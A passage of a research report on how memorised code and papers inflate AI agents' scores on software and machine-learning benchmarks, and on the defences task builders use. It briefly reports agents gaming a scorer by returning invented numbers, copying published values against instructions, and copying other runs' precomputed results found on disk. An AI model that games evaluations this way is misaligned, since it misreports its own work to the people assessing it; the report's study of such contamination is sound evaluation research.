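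The new tasks come from SWE-rebench, and the way its builders collect them helps to explain the 17%. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that gathers resolved issues from thousands of Python projects. It acknowledges that some of the resulting tasks may be badly described, or impossible to solve from the issue alone, which lowers scores for reasons unrelated to memory. So the gap between 46.8% on old tasks and 17.3% on new ones doesn't isolate the effect of memory, and neither do the gaps in the paper's own comparison. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of tasks from March and April 2025, while Qwen2.5-72B went from 11.3% to 9.3%. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each model five times, and the standard errors are below two points, but those errors cover only variation between runs, not differences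 in the kind of task.

Disguising the same task avoids that problem, so the 11.2-point fall is better evidence of memory's effect than a much larger gap between two benchmarks. It still doesn't measure that effect exactly. Some of the fall probably comes from added difficulty. But the disguise leaves some memory usable, because a model that remembers the logic of a repair can apply it under new names, and an agent may even recognise Django from its structure. Familiarity with the repository plausibly added several points to these models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. All four were small or older models, and nobody has published the same experiment on the strongest current ones.

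### Agents that copy the original code

*E2E-SWE* (Meta, October 2026) tests much stronger models. It gives an agent an empty workspace and a written specification of a real public project, and asks it to build the project without network access. An engineer and a language model together write the specification and hidden tests for each of the 186 tasks. An agent succeeds only if its code passes every test. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 67.7% of the time.

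The original projects are on GitHub, so a model could in principle reproduce them from memory. To find out how often this happens, *E2E-SWE* uses *12-gram containment*, the share of the agent's code that also appears word for word in the original. Software splits the code into tokens (names, symbols, numbers) and takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens. If G₁₂ is the collection of such runs in the agent's code and R₁₂ the collection in the original, then

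containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|.

A run that occurs several times counts as often as it occurs in both.

Suppose the agent writes a file of 31 tokens, which contains 20 overlapping runs of 12 tokens. If the first 21 tokens match the original and the rest are new, ten runs match and containment is 10/20, or 50%. If the agent instead reproduces all 31 tokens but renames one variable, at token 16, the 12 runs that include that token no longer match, and containment falls from 100% to 40%. Renaming one variable therefore hides most of the copying in a passage this short. High containment is strong evidence of copying, but low containment doesn't rule it out, because the model may only have changed the names.

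Containment also divides by the size of the agent's code, which is generally much smaller than the original project's. An agent that copies one module perfectly and leaves out the rest can therefore have a containment score close to 100%.

Here are the results for five of the 13 models. The pass rates average four runs, and containment comes from one.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks over 50% contained | Tasks over 75% contained | Highest containment |
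|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | 95% |

Eight of the 13 models never scored above 50% on any task. A model can do well on these tasks without much verbatim copying, since GPT-5.6 Sol came third overall and did almost none.

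For the three Claude models that copied most, *E2E-SWE* compares the success rate on tasks with over 50% containment to the rate on all other tasks. The rate on the high-containment tasks was 0.6 points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. Copying more than half of its code from the original seems to help a model surprisingly little.

These differences are imprecise because the copied groups are so small. For Opus 5, the comparison is between 25 tasks and 161, so the standard error is roughly √(0.677 × 0.323 × (1/25 + 1/161)), or 10 points, if each task counts once. The 95% margin is therefore about 20 points in either direction, and the other two models have similar margins. The results are consistent with no benefit, and also with a benefit larger than any in the disguise experiment. The tasks also weren't split at random. A model is more likely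 to have memorised famous projects, and those may be harder to rebuild, which would hide some of the benefit.

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild 200 public programs from a working copy of the program and its documentation. In one variant, Yang and colleagues tried to block copying altogether by requiring a different programming language from the original. Scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 dropped noticeably, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. Verbatim copying is a poor explanation for Opus 4.6's drop. Claude models copied in *E2E-SWE* and GPT models didn't, but Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33% containment there. Yang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the gains, that models are bad at choosing a language and the rule pushed some of them towards one that suited them better. The share of solutions mainly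 in Python rose from 36% to 51%.

### Knowing where to look

The disguise experiment suggests that familiarity raises scores by several points, while *E2E-SWE* finds little sign that copied code helps. Both results can be right because the two studies measure different kinds of memory in different kinds of task.

An agent fixing a bug in Django has to find a few lines among hundreds of files. Someone who knows the project can skip most of that search, which the disguise made harder. Two studies suggest that models have this kind of familiarity. Liang and colleagues found that models could often name the file to change from the bug report alone, and did so more often for SWE-bench's own projects than for others. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. Clear bug reports must explain some of that,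 but familiarity with a project would also lead an agent straight to the right file.

An agent in *E2E-SWE* starts with the complete specification and an empty folder, so it has nothing to search, and knowing the original's layout saves no time. Remembering the code could help, but the remembered code has to be complete and correct to be useful, since the agent fails if any test fails. A model that has memorised 80% of a project still has to work out the other 20% and make the two fit together.

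The comparison within *E2E-SWE* also can't separate models that remember from models that don't. A model may remember how a project solves its hardest problem and write that solution in its own words. The task then counts as not copied under the containment measure, and if the memory helped, it raises the success rate of the group used to estimate performance without memory. The small differences are evidence that verbatim copying adds little beyond whatever else the model remembers, but not that memory as a whole adds little.

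The two studies also used different models. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 are far more capable than GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger agent may gain less from remembering a repository because it can solve more tasks without that help. I know of no experiment that tests this directly on one set of tasks, so I can't say how much of the gap between the studies comes from the models.

### What carries over to machine-learning tasks

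If most of the benefit comes from knowing where to look, it should shrink in small research repositories. The NanoGPT speedrun has one training script, and an agent can read all of it in a few minutes. Even doubling the exploration would add little to the total time, since the agent spends most of it waiting for training runs. Familiar names could still help in a large machine-learning library, which an agent has to search much as it searches Django.

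Knowing the method should matter more. In software tasks, the issue usually implies what the fix must do, and the hard part is finding where to make it and getting the details right. In the speedrun, the model can see the starting script, and the hard part is thinking of a change that makes training faster. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues gives credit for approaching the next human record, so a model that remembers that record's trick has most of what it needs. Pseudocode hints helped o3-mini recover far more of the speedup, which gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the method helps. Zhao and colleagues expect separating memory from skill to become more necessary as scores approach the maximum.

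Partial memory also helps more when the score is a measurement such as training speed, because a half-remembered optimisation that makes training 5% faster gets credit for the 5%. In *E2E-SWE* and SWE-bench, a half-remembered fix that fails one hidden test gets no credit.

When a research task asks for a number or a finding, a model can score by remembering the published answer without running anything. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, tested for this by removing the tools for running code and making the models guess every answer. They got fewer than 9% right, though the paper warns that this isn't a strict upper limit on contamination. Copying from the paper provided with the task was a larger problem. When the results in the text were left unmasked, some agents scored 15–20% higher or more because they copied the values despite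 instructions not to. A test that measures the agent's own output, such as training time or accuracy on hidden data, gives no credit for a remembered number.

Direct tests of memory on machine-learning tasks are few and weak. The closest parallel to rewording the issue is in *MLE-bench* (2024), a collection of 75 Kaggle competitions. *MLE-bench* rewrote every competition's description by hand to remove its name and any reference to Kaggle, then ran GPT-4o ten times on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o reached medal standard on 8.5% of competitions with the original text (± 0.6) and 8.4% with the rewritten text (± 1.0). That agrees with the near-zero effect of rewording in SWE-bench Verified, but the test has the same weakness as the 110 new tasks, since a score of 8.5% can't fall far. The datasets were also unchanged, so a model could have recognised a competition from its files and column names.

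Current agents score much higher, so their scores could fall much further. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that a single session of a simple agent using the open-weight model GLM 5.2 won medals on 55.7% of attempts at 14 *MLE-bench* competitions. Repeating the disguise with an agent like that would be far more informative than the 2024 result.

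Brilliantov and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears indirectly on memory. In one condition, the model saw the task and a summary of the data, had to reply with a complete script, and got only error messages to help it debug. In the other, it could open the files and run code as it worked. The model had six hours in each. The strongest models did much better with hands-on access. If they had been winning medals mainly by reciting old Kaggle solutions, the gap should have been smaller. But a recited solution still has to be fitted to the data, so the result limits the role of pure recitation without ruling out remembered ideas.

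*FIRE-Bench* (2026) comes closest to an old-versus-new comparison on machine-learning research. Agents design and run experiments to rediscover a published paper's findings, and a model compares their conclusions with the paper's, claim by claim. The study compares scores on papers from before and after the training cutoff of each of the two models tested, at three levels of difficulty. Agents scored higher on older papers in three of the six comparisons and on newer papers in the other three. On medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 44.5 for older papers and 23.1 for newer ones, a gap that memory could explain, but on hard tasks it scored 22.6 for older papers and 31.0 for newer ones.

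Each group contains one to eight papers, so only a very large effect would have shown up. The builders add that an agent that has seen the paper still has to write and run the code. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the judge scores the written conclusion, and an agent that remembers the finding can look for that result and stop when it gets it.

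## How are public machine-learning repositories turned into tasks, and how is exposure limited?

A research repository normally contains code for the paper's method, which is the answer to the most obvious task. Task builders therefore delete the method, ask for a better result than the paper's, or ask for work that nobody has done on the project. They also try to stop the agent from finding the answer elsewhere or remembering it.

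### Deleting a paper's contribution

FrontierCS 2, which Mang and colleagues released in October 2026, gives the fullest account of deletion. All but one of its 48 tasks start from code that researchers published for their own papers. Fifteen concern machine learning or the systems that run it, and the rest come from fields such as databases, networking and cryptography.

One of the fifteen is SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up models that generate video. Most of these models' running time goes to attention, which relates every part of the video to every other part. SVG-EAR computes some blocks of attention exactly and estimates the rest from the averages of clusters of similar parts. The amount of exact computation is fixed, and SVG-EAR uses it on the blocks where the estimates would be furthest off.

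To make the task, Mang and colleagues deleted the class that does this, along with three of its routines. One averages each cluster, another chooses which pairs of clusters to compute, and the third computes those pairs while estimating the others. The agent has to write the missing functions, which the rest of the repository still calls, and it may edit only the files that held them.

The thresholds come from running the paper's code on the paper's own workloads. The agent's version may take at most 0.96 times as long, and its image quality must stay within 0.25 decibels of the paper's version on PSNR, 0.01 on SSIM and 0.005 on LPIPS. The agent has five hours and can submit up to 25 patches for a score on a development set of videos. It then names one final patch, which passes only if it meets all four thresholds on every clip in a held-out set.

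None of the 12 agents passed. Most wrote code that was faster than the original on every clip, but none stayed within every image-quality band. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It kept the original design, but every few steps it computed the exact attention for a few real queries to measure an error that the original only predicts. Its code was faster than the original on every clip, and its videos were on average closer to those made with full attention, but it failed on image quality in two clips.

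The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each agent tried each task once, so the 58% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way.

A deletion like this leaves some of the solution's structure visible. If the remaining code still calls a function for choosing cluster pairs, the agent can infer that the solution chooses cluster pairs. So the fact that GPT-6 Astra kept the paper's design is not evidence that it remembered the paper.

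Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to remove the outline as well, so that the agent would have to come up with its own method. They started from 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 extracted practical facts from each paper, and filters for public code, public data and modest hardware requirements cut the list to 90. People then chose five, on subjects ranging from time-series explanation to reinforcement learning.

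Deleting a paper's method was hard because it is rarely one function, and parts of it appear in shared utilities, configuration files and the names of command-line options. One of the five papers proposes a variant of LoRA, a common way of adapting a large model by training a small add-on to its weights. The repository needs ordinary LoRA to run the paper's comparison methods, but the variant's scaling code was mixed in with it. Two authors edited such cases by hand and reconciled their changes. They also tried using language-model agents, which did the job badly.

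Garikaparthi and colleagues list hard cases in which possible hints of the method remain, although they also say that none do. In the LoRA repository they kept a file that could steer agents towards LoRA, because the baselines depend on it. In the time-series repository they kept folders that mention "our" method. When they examined more than 20 runs on the LoRA task, every agent had combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They think the visible baseline code often led agents to this approach. The files left in a repository can therefore lead an agent towards a family of solutions even if it remembers nothing of the original work.

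### Asking for a better result

The published method doesn't need to be deleted from the repository if it is only the starting point. In the benchmark by Moukpe and colleagues, for example, the agent has the paper and its code and must beat the published score. An automated filter found about 380 candidate papers published after January 2024 with public code and data and a well-defined metric, and manual checks reduced these to 48.

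The score is the percentage improvement over the published figure. Where lower is better,

S = 100 × (M_baseline − M_agent) / M_baseline,

and anything below zero counts as zero. One task asks for better predictions of molecular properties than a published model whose mean absolute error is 0.065. An agent that reached 0.063 would score 100 × 0.002/0.065, or about 3.1. The baseline is the number printed in the paper, so where a rerun of the unchanged code happens to come out slightly ahead of it, the agent gains credit for nothing.

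GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs with a standard harness and four six-hour attempts per task. Moukpe and colleagues' harness, which explores several lines of work and backtracks, raised the success rate to 33.9%. With two 12-hour attempts, the rate reached 49.0%.

The agent is given the paper and the code, so remembering them gives it almost no advantage, but remembering later work would help it a great deal. The tasks use popular datasets, such as Stanford Cars for recognising car models and CNN/Daily Mail for summarising news, so any better method since published on the same data is an answer. According to Garikaparthi and colleagues, GPT-5's training data runs to the end of September 2024, so that data could include successors published up to eight months after the earliest papers in the set.

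### Giving a real repository new work

A builder can avoid this by inventing the request. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 tasks built from 31 public machine-learning repositories. The tasks concern running models in production rather than research, and include checking incoming data, serving predictions and monitoring for errors.

Tran and colleagues froze a copy of each repository and recorded its exact version. An automated generator then collected evidence about what the project does, looked for gaps, and turned a gap into a request. A request for monitoring, for example, had to concern a prediction path or a log that the project already had. For each request, the generator produced a reference solution and a plausible wrong one, such as a release check that never fails anything, and then wrote the tests. Tran and colleagues accepted a task only if the reference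 solution passed all the tests and the wrong one failed at least one new test for the intended reason. The best of six agents solved 31.2% of the tasks, though it passed 68.7% of the individual tests.

They had considered reusing real code changes. Their classifier picked out 25 from SWE-bench that looked like production machine-learning work, but two annotators judged each one, and both agreed with the classifier on only 12.

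The generator wrote new solutions, so no model can have memorized them from the project. But the repositories are public, and a model may know them. Because both the requests and the solutions are machine-written, the solutions are also likely to resemble what another language model would write by default. Common patterns are therefore likely to help a model more on these tasks than on changes made by a project's own developers. Tran and colleagues have also published the tasks, so later models may train on them.

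The company Datacurve had people write the requests for *DeepSWE*, a set of general software tasks. None is specific to machine learning, but the method would carry over directly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, *DeepSWE* contains 113 original tasks in 91 active open-source repositories and five programming languages, and the projects never merged any of the changes the tasks ask for. A task-specific program checks what the agent's code does, not how it is written. The tasks are deliberately spread across many repositories, which limits how much an agent can gain from knowing any single project. The talk *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), by one of Datacurve's engineers, gives the median as one task per repository.

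Original tasks need original tests because there is no developers' fix to take them from. Writing them is extra work, but it avoids hidden tests that require a name the request never mentions, like the `edit_only` parameter in Django. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports how Datacurve checked its tests. It drew 30 tasks at random from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By the judge's standard, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of right ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. Datacurve was assessing its own product, and the judge can be wrong, but the gap is large. Datacurve has published the reference solutions and tests with the tasks, so protection against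 exposure is strongest for models trained before the release.

The closest equivalent for machine-learning research is *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which contains 12 extensions to published papers, mostly on language processing. For each extension, an expert describes an experiment that the original authors did not run, and the agent has to implement it in their code. One of the papers tested whether models can learn an invented word from a definition in the prompt. The extension replaces the invented words with real English words of chosen frequencies, to test whether a word's existing meaning interferes with learning the new one.

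The agent's experiment has to produce the same numbers as the expert's. Where the result varies from run to run, Edwards and colleagues ran the expert's solution five times with different random seeds and accepted anything within two standard deviations of the mean. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so if results are normally distributed, a correct solution with a fresh seed would fall outside the range about 14% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. They reduced this risk by fixing the seeds wherever they could, and they found no correct solution that their range rejected. The best agent of 2025 succeeded about 33% of the time, and extra hints from the experts raised the best result to less than 44%.

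Edwards and colleagues keep the solutions in private Bitbucket repositories. They avoided GitHub because developers have trained models on its data and might have included some private repositories. Two of the 12 extensions come from other published papers, so only their implementation in the original code is new. Their earlier publication matters less than it would in other tests, because the instructions give the agent the idea.

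### Which defences work against memory

Builders use five main defences alongside these methods. Cutting off the network, removing version history and hiding the scorer stop an agent from looking up the answer while it works, but don't affect what the model already remembers. The other two, choosing recent papers and demanding more than the published result, guard against remembered answers.

| Defence | Knowledge of the solution | Repository familiarity | Common patterns | Published method and result |
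|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers after the training cutoff | Prevents it, for older models | Prevents most of it, for older models | No effect | Prevents it, unless the ideas appeared earlier |
| No network | Prevents lookup only | Prevents lookup only | Little effect | Prevents lookup only |
| No version history | Prevents lookup in the project folder | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Private scorer and reference | Prevents lookup in the task files | No effect | No effect | No effect |
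| Demanding more than the paper's result | Makes it worth less | No effect | No effect | Makes it worth less |

The two ways to reduce an AI system's familiarity with a project are to choose a recent repository and to disguise the project by renaming, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Papers newer than the model

Garikaparthi and colleagues used GPT-5's cutoff of 30 September 2024 as their reference date and chose papers from conferences that published their proceedings after January 2025. They also checked when each paper first appeared as a preprint. Two appeared on 21 and 23 October 2024, about three weeks after the cutoff. The five repositories were also obscure, and a year after those preprints none had more than 64 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub.

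Using work published after a model's training cutoff is the only defence that covers the solution, the repository and the published method at once, but the cutoff differs between models. Garikaparthi and colleagues went on to test Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which are newer than GPT-5, so GPT-5's cutoff does not show whether they had seen the material. There is no sign that exposure helped them, because neither agent matched the published result on the main part of any task.

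A paper can also be newer than the model but build mostly on older work. For example, training data that doesn't include the LoRA variant will still cover LoRA well.

Mang and colleagues did not rely on publication dates to limit exposure. Their source papers go back to 2008. The machine-learning papers are all from 2025 or 2026, but the training data of some current models runs to mid-2026 and could include many of them.

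### Cutting off lookup

In FrontierCS 2, the agent can reach the outside only through a program that relays its model calls and patches, so it can't download the authors' code. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since researchers normally search the literature.

Garikaparthi and colleagues kept web search but filtered it. They blocked 160 addresses, including copies of the papers on preprint servers, mirror sites, code repositories and the authors' own pages. They also limited results by date, but their paper gives the limit as October 2024 in one place and 31 December 2024 in another. The later date would let the two October preprints through, so only the blocked addresses would keep the agent from them. Claude Code, the harness they used for Opus 4.5, has no date filter. A list of addresses blocks only the copies someone thought to include, and summaries, forum threads and follow-up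 papers also describe a popular paper's method.

Version history is easier to deal with but easy to overlook. Git, the system most projects use, stores every saved version of the code, so an agent with a full copy of the repository can read a later fix with a single command. In deletion tasks, the earlier history contains the code that the builder removed. The builder therefore has to discard the whole history and start a new one, not just cut it off at the starting point, and check that no installed package includes the missing method. An original task in a public repository avoids this problem unless the project has since made the same change.

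In an early trial on the time-series task, Claude Code couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders from five earlier runs, and copied their precomputed results into its own workspace. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed this before their final runs by isolating the workspaces.

### Keeping the scorer private

Scorers differ considerably in how much of them the agent can see or modify. Mang and colleagues run theirs in a separate sandbox. After each submission, the agent learns its development score and how many workloads met each threshold, but never the reference's score. The agent can still learn something from this feedback over 25 submissions, because it can keep adjusting its patch until the counts improve. The held-out set is meant to catch patches that fit only the development workloads.

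Garikaparthi and colleagues let the agent read and run the grading script, and a second agent checks afterwards whether the first altered it. Moukpe and colleagues' scorer calls an evaluation function that the agent itself supplies, so the agent could return an invented number. They look for this by running automated checks on the code and training logs and having a language model review the run. With the standard harness, agents gamed the scorer in up to 47.9% of runs. They found no gaming with their own harness, though they did not estimate how often their checks miss it or flag it wrongly.

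A private scorer makes the result more trustworthy, but it prevents models from recalling a solution only if that solution isn't available elsewhere. Mang and colleagues keep their reference patch secret, but the patch restores code that is already public. Edwards and colleagues' solutions have never been online, so hiding them also protects the tasks against future models. Mang and colleagues hold back more than 100 further tasks to get the same protection.

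### Why beating the authors' code is only a partial defence

A model that remembers a repository's original code can pass a task that only requires matching that code's performance. Requiring the agent to beat the original prevents it from passing through recall alone. Recall could still help an agent that has time left to improve on the remembered code, but it is unclear how much.

An agent that could recall the original code would have a large advantage in the SVG-EAR task. Three of the four thresholds only require image quality close to the original code's, so the agent would meet them immediately. It would then need to make the code 4% faster without losing that quality. Most of the 12 agents managed a speedup but failed on quality, which the recalled code would have fixed. None passed, which suggests that none could reproduce the code closely, or that the 4% speedup is harder than it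 looks.

More generally, suppose a model remembers the reference on a share m of the tasks. It passes a task with probability a when it remembers the reference and b when it doesn't. Its pass rate is

m·a + (1 − m)·b,

and memory adds m(a − b) to what it would have scored otherwise. Take m = 0.3, with made-up values for the rest. If matching the authors is enough, a might be close to 1 and b about 0.6, and memory adds 12 points. If the agent has to beat them, a might fall to 0.6 and b to 0.4, and memory adds 6. The contribution disappears only if a equals b, which would mean that starting from the authors' working code is no help in improving on it. Nobody has measured a and b on these tasks.

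The reference that a model has to beat is also the authors' code, not the best known method. Researchers have had 18 years to improve on a 2008 paper, so a model that remembers a better method can beat the reference without inventing anything. Moukpe and colleagues' tasks have the same weakness, though there has been less time for better methods to appear. Task builders could reduce the problem by searching for later results before they set the reference, as Lyu and colleagues did when they supplied the strongest established method they could reproduce, but they would have to repeat the search as new methods are published.

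No defence against exposure removes common patterns, and it's not clear that a builder should want to remove them. In one FrontierCS 2 task, a client reads a database entry without revealing which one. Mang and colleagues' server sends a check value for every group of entries with each reply. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, the same construction that RAID-6 disk arrays use to recover from two failed disks. This cut the size of each lookup far more than any other passing run did. The model presumably learned about RAID-6 in training, but using it here is the sort of transfer that people value in a researcher. Mang and colleagues noticed it only when they read the patches, because a run that saves a few bytes counts the same toward the pass rate.

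Reading patches is also the best available way to tell a remembered solution from a new one. In a task about scheduling network packets, Gemini 4 Argon kept the original memory layout and resolved a slow check earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 moved all the counters from memory into registers. Both designs were faster than the original and clearly different from it.

Remembering the published method is less useful than remembering the code, at least for weaker agents. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a short description of each deleted method's core idea. Scored as a fraction of the published result, the hinted runs averaged 0.53, against 0.39 for ordinary runs. No hinted run beat the supplied baselines, which would have scored about 0.95 if submitted unchanged. GPT-5 understood the ideas but often couldn't get them to work. For one task, it planned a faithful version of the method, but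 the component meant to generate training data never produced any. An agent that can reliably implement what it is told would gain more from the same hint, so remembering the idea becomes a bigger advantage in deletion tasks as agents improve, even if the model has never seen the code.

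## What does code written from scratch keep out, and what still gets in?

A test builder who deletes a method from a public repository still gives the agent public code. Writing the code from scratch avoids that, because a model can't have memorized a file that didn't exist when its training data ended. But the problem in the file may be much older, and the model may have learned it well in training. The best-documented example is the hiring test that Hume wrote for performance engineers at Anthropic, who make its models train and run faster. He tried the test on Anthropic's newest models and rewrote it each time they caught up with the candidates.

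### A test on an invented chip

Companies train large models on accelerators, chips designed to do many calculations in parallel. Hume's simulator models an imaginary accelerator that resembles Google's TPUs. Candidates speed up a slow program that runs on it, using a viewer that shows them every instruction.

The chip has features that make real accelerators hard to program. An ordinary processor keeps recently used data in fast memory automatically, but on this chip the program has to move the data there itself. One instruction can start several operations in the same cycle if the programmer finds operations that don't depend on each other. Vector operations apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. The original chip also had several cores.

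The slow program sends many items down a tree, picking a branch at each level. Suppose that moving one item down one level takes six operations and there are 800 such moves. At one operation per cycle, they take 4,800 cycles. Vector operations that handle eight items at once cut that to 600, and running three of these operations per cycle cuts it to 200. Real programs fall short of this because some operations have to wait for the results of others, and because memory may not deliver data fast enough to keep the chip busy.

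Hume chose tree traversal because most performance engineers hadn't worked on deep learning. Few candidates had seen the classic problem that inspired it, running decision trees quickly with vector operations. The test was first used in early 2024, with a four-hour limit and AI tools allowed, and over 1,000 people have taken it.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the start of a second version of the test. He also wrote cleaner starting code, added features to the chip, dropped the extra cores and cut the limit to two hours.

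The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then needed Hume's hint, described earlier, to get past a memory limit. By the end of the second hour it had matched the best human two-hour result, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

Hume's published cycle counts are comparable with the second version. Documentation hosted by Mintlify gives the two starting points.

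| Program | Cycles | Speedup over the unoptimised program |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised original | 147,734 | 1× |
| Starting code for the second version | 18,532 | 8× |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in a special harness | 2,164 | 68× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about the best human result in two hours) | 1,790 | 83× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 | 94× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 | 99× |
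| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | 108× |

When Hume published the test in January 2026, the fastest human solution, written without a time limit, was still substantially better than any of these.

### Two redesigns

Hume based his next attempt on one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic, which was transposing a grid of numbers, or turning its rows into columns. The memory is split into banks, and reads or writes that hit the same bank at the same time have to wait for each other, so the order of the moves matters a lot. He reduced this to a simpler problem on a simulated machine, and Claude wrote the code in under a day.

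Claude Opus 4.5 avoided moving the data by transposing the whole computation, which Hume hadn't thought of and which wouldn't have worked in his real case. He changed the problem to rule that out. The model then made progress but missed the best solution, and he thought he had his new test. When he gave it a larger reasoning budget, it solved the problem and knew the tricks for avoiding clashes between banks. He put this down to training data.

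Hume then looked for something that few people had written about. Zachtronics makes puzzle games in which players program small, unusual machines, some with room for only about ten instructions and one or two stored values. A good solution might use the machine's current position in its program to store information. Hume wrote a set of puzzles in this style, with a tiny instruction set, and scored solutions by the number of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, which he rated medium-hard. He wrote more, and his colleagues confirmed that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model.

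The puzzles look much less like the job, because small puzzles leave out most of the hard debugging, system design and correctness checking that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on. Hume regrets the loss but writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". But early scores on the new test correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, so a test can predict job performance without resembling the job.

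### Familiarity or skill?

Code written from scratch can still pose a familiar problem, as the transposition problem shows. Claude couldn't have remembered Hume's simulated machine or his starting program, but it could use general knowledge about transposing data and avoiding bank conflicts.

Claude may have succeeded by reasoning well rather than by recall, and several details of the case point that way. The idea of transposing the whole computation was new to Hume, though it may be a known trick elsewhere. Claude needed more reasoning time to find the final solution, and a remembered answer shouldn't need much. On the tree problem, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 by a wide margin, although both had presumably read much the same textbooks on vector operations.

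An older interview question supports the same view. In 2023, Hume replaced questions about common tasks, which early Claude models already knew how to do, with one based on a niche problem he had solved at work. He meant it to require more problem-solving than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. If the question was as obscure as he thought, the newer model probably got further because it was better at solving problems.

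The success of the puzzles doesn't settle the matter either, because they differ from the transposition problem in how much people have written about them, what they score, how many separate problems they contain, and which tools are available (Hume left out any visualiser or debugger). Any of these differences could explain why Claude did worse. Separating recall from skill would take two problems that are equally hard for a person new to both, only one of them widely discussed. Hume was trying to hire engineers and had no reason to run that experiment. He also tested the puzzles against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since.

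### New frames around public code

In machine learning, test code that looks purpose-built often contains public code. For example, each of the 140 tasks in MLS-Bench, by Lyu and colleagues, asks for a better version of one named component, such as an optimizer, a loss function or an attention mechanism, and the agent may edit only the lines that implement it. The task catalogue lists a public project as the source of the training and evaluation code for 107 tasks, marks 30 as custom and gives no source for the other three. Twelve tasks run on nanoGPT, the small public training program that the nanoGPT speedrun is named after.

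Lyu and colleagues trim these projects by a fixed procedure. They make the editable region just wide enough to hold every established strong method for the problem. They then rewrite each method inside the region and check that it reproduces its published performance, revising the task if it doesn't. They restrict settings that all methods share, such as the batch size, to narrow ranges, and cap the size of the agent's model so that the agent can't win by using a bigger one. The agent sees the relevant files and the rewritten methods, and has 20 actions, at most three of which can be test runs.

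The agent is given these methods, including Muon, so it gains nothing by recalling them. It could still gain by recalling a method that Lyu and colleagues couldn't reproduce or one that appeared after they built the task.

The 30 custom tasks are a rough check on whether new code makes a difference. All 11 tasks in the deep learning area use custom code, but their subjects are among the most studied in the field, such as choosing a better activation function for an image classifier. The five agents averaged 35.9 points there, against 41.3 for the best human methods. In reinforcement learning, where all 13 tasks run on public projects, the agents averaged 18.6, against 35.2 for the human methods. The two areas differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much public code helps. The deep learning scores do show that agents can do fairly well in code they haven't seen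 when the problem is standard.

Giving agents the best methods has a side effect, because they copy them. To measure this, Lyu and colleagues compute how closely a submission's code resembles each supplied method, and then average those methods' scores, weighted by similarity:

q = Σ sᵢβᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the similarity to method i and βᵢ is that method's score. If a submission has a similarity of 0.6 to a method that scores 50 and 0.2 to one that scores 20, then q is (30 + 4)/0.8, or 42.5. Agents whose code resembled better methods scored higher, and the trend was significant on its own for the three weakest models. Expert reviewers also found that agents mostly recombined the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. This copying is from the prompt, so it doesn't reveal what the models remembered from training.

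### Starting with almost no code

Another way to keep public code out of a task is to supply hardly any code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the agent must raise its score on a particular test. This stage of development is called post-training. The agent gets internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starting code, training data or settings.

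The agents filled the gap with public code. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and used one of two standard tools from the company Hugging Face. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and mostly in a small share of tasks. Rank and colleagues think agents find simple fine-tuning easy because it is common on the internet, and therefore in the agents' training data. That is plausible, but fine-tuning is also a sensible choice for someone with ten hours and one chip, so their shared choice isn't strong evidence that the agents were relying on recall.

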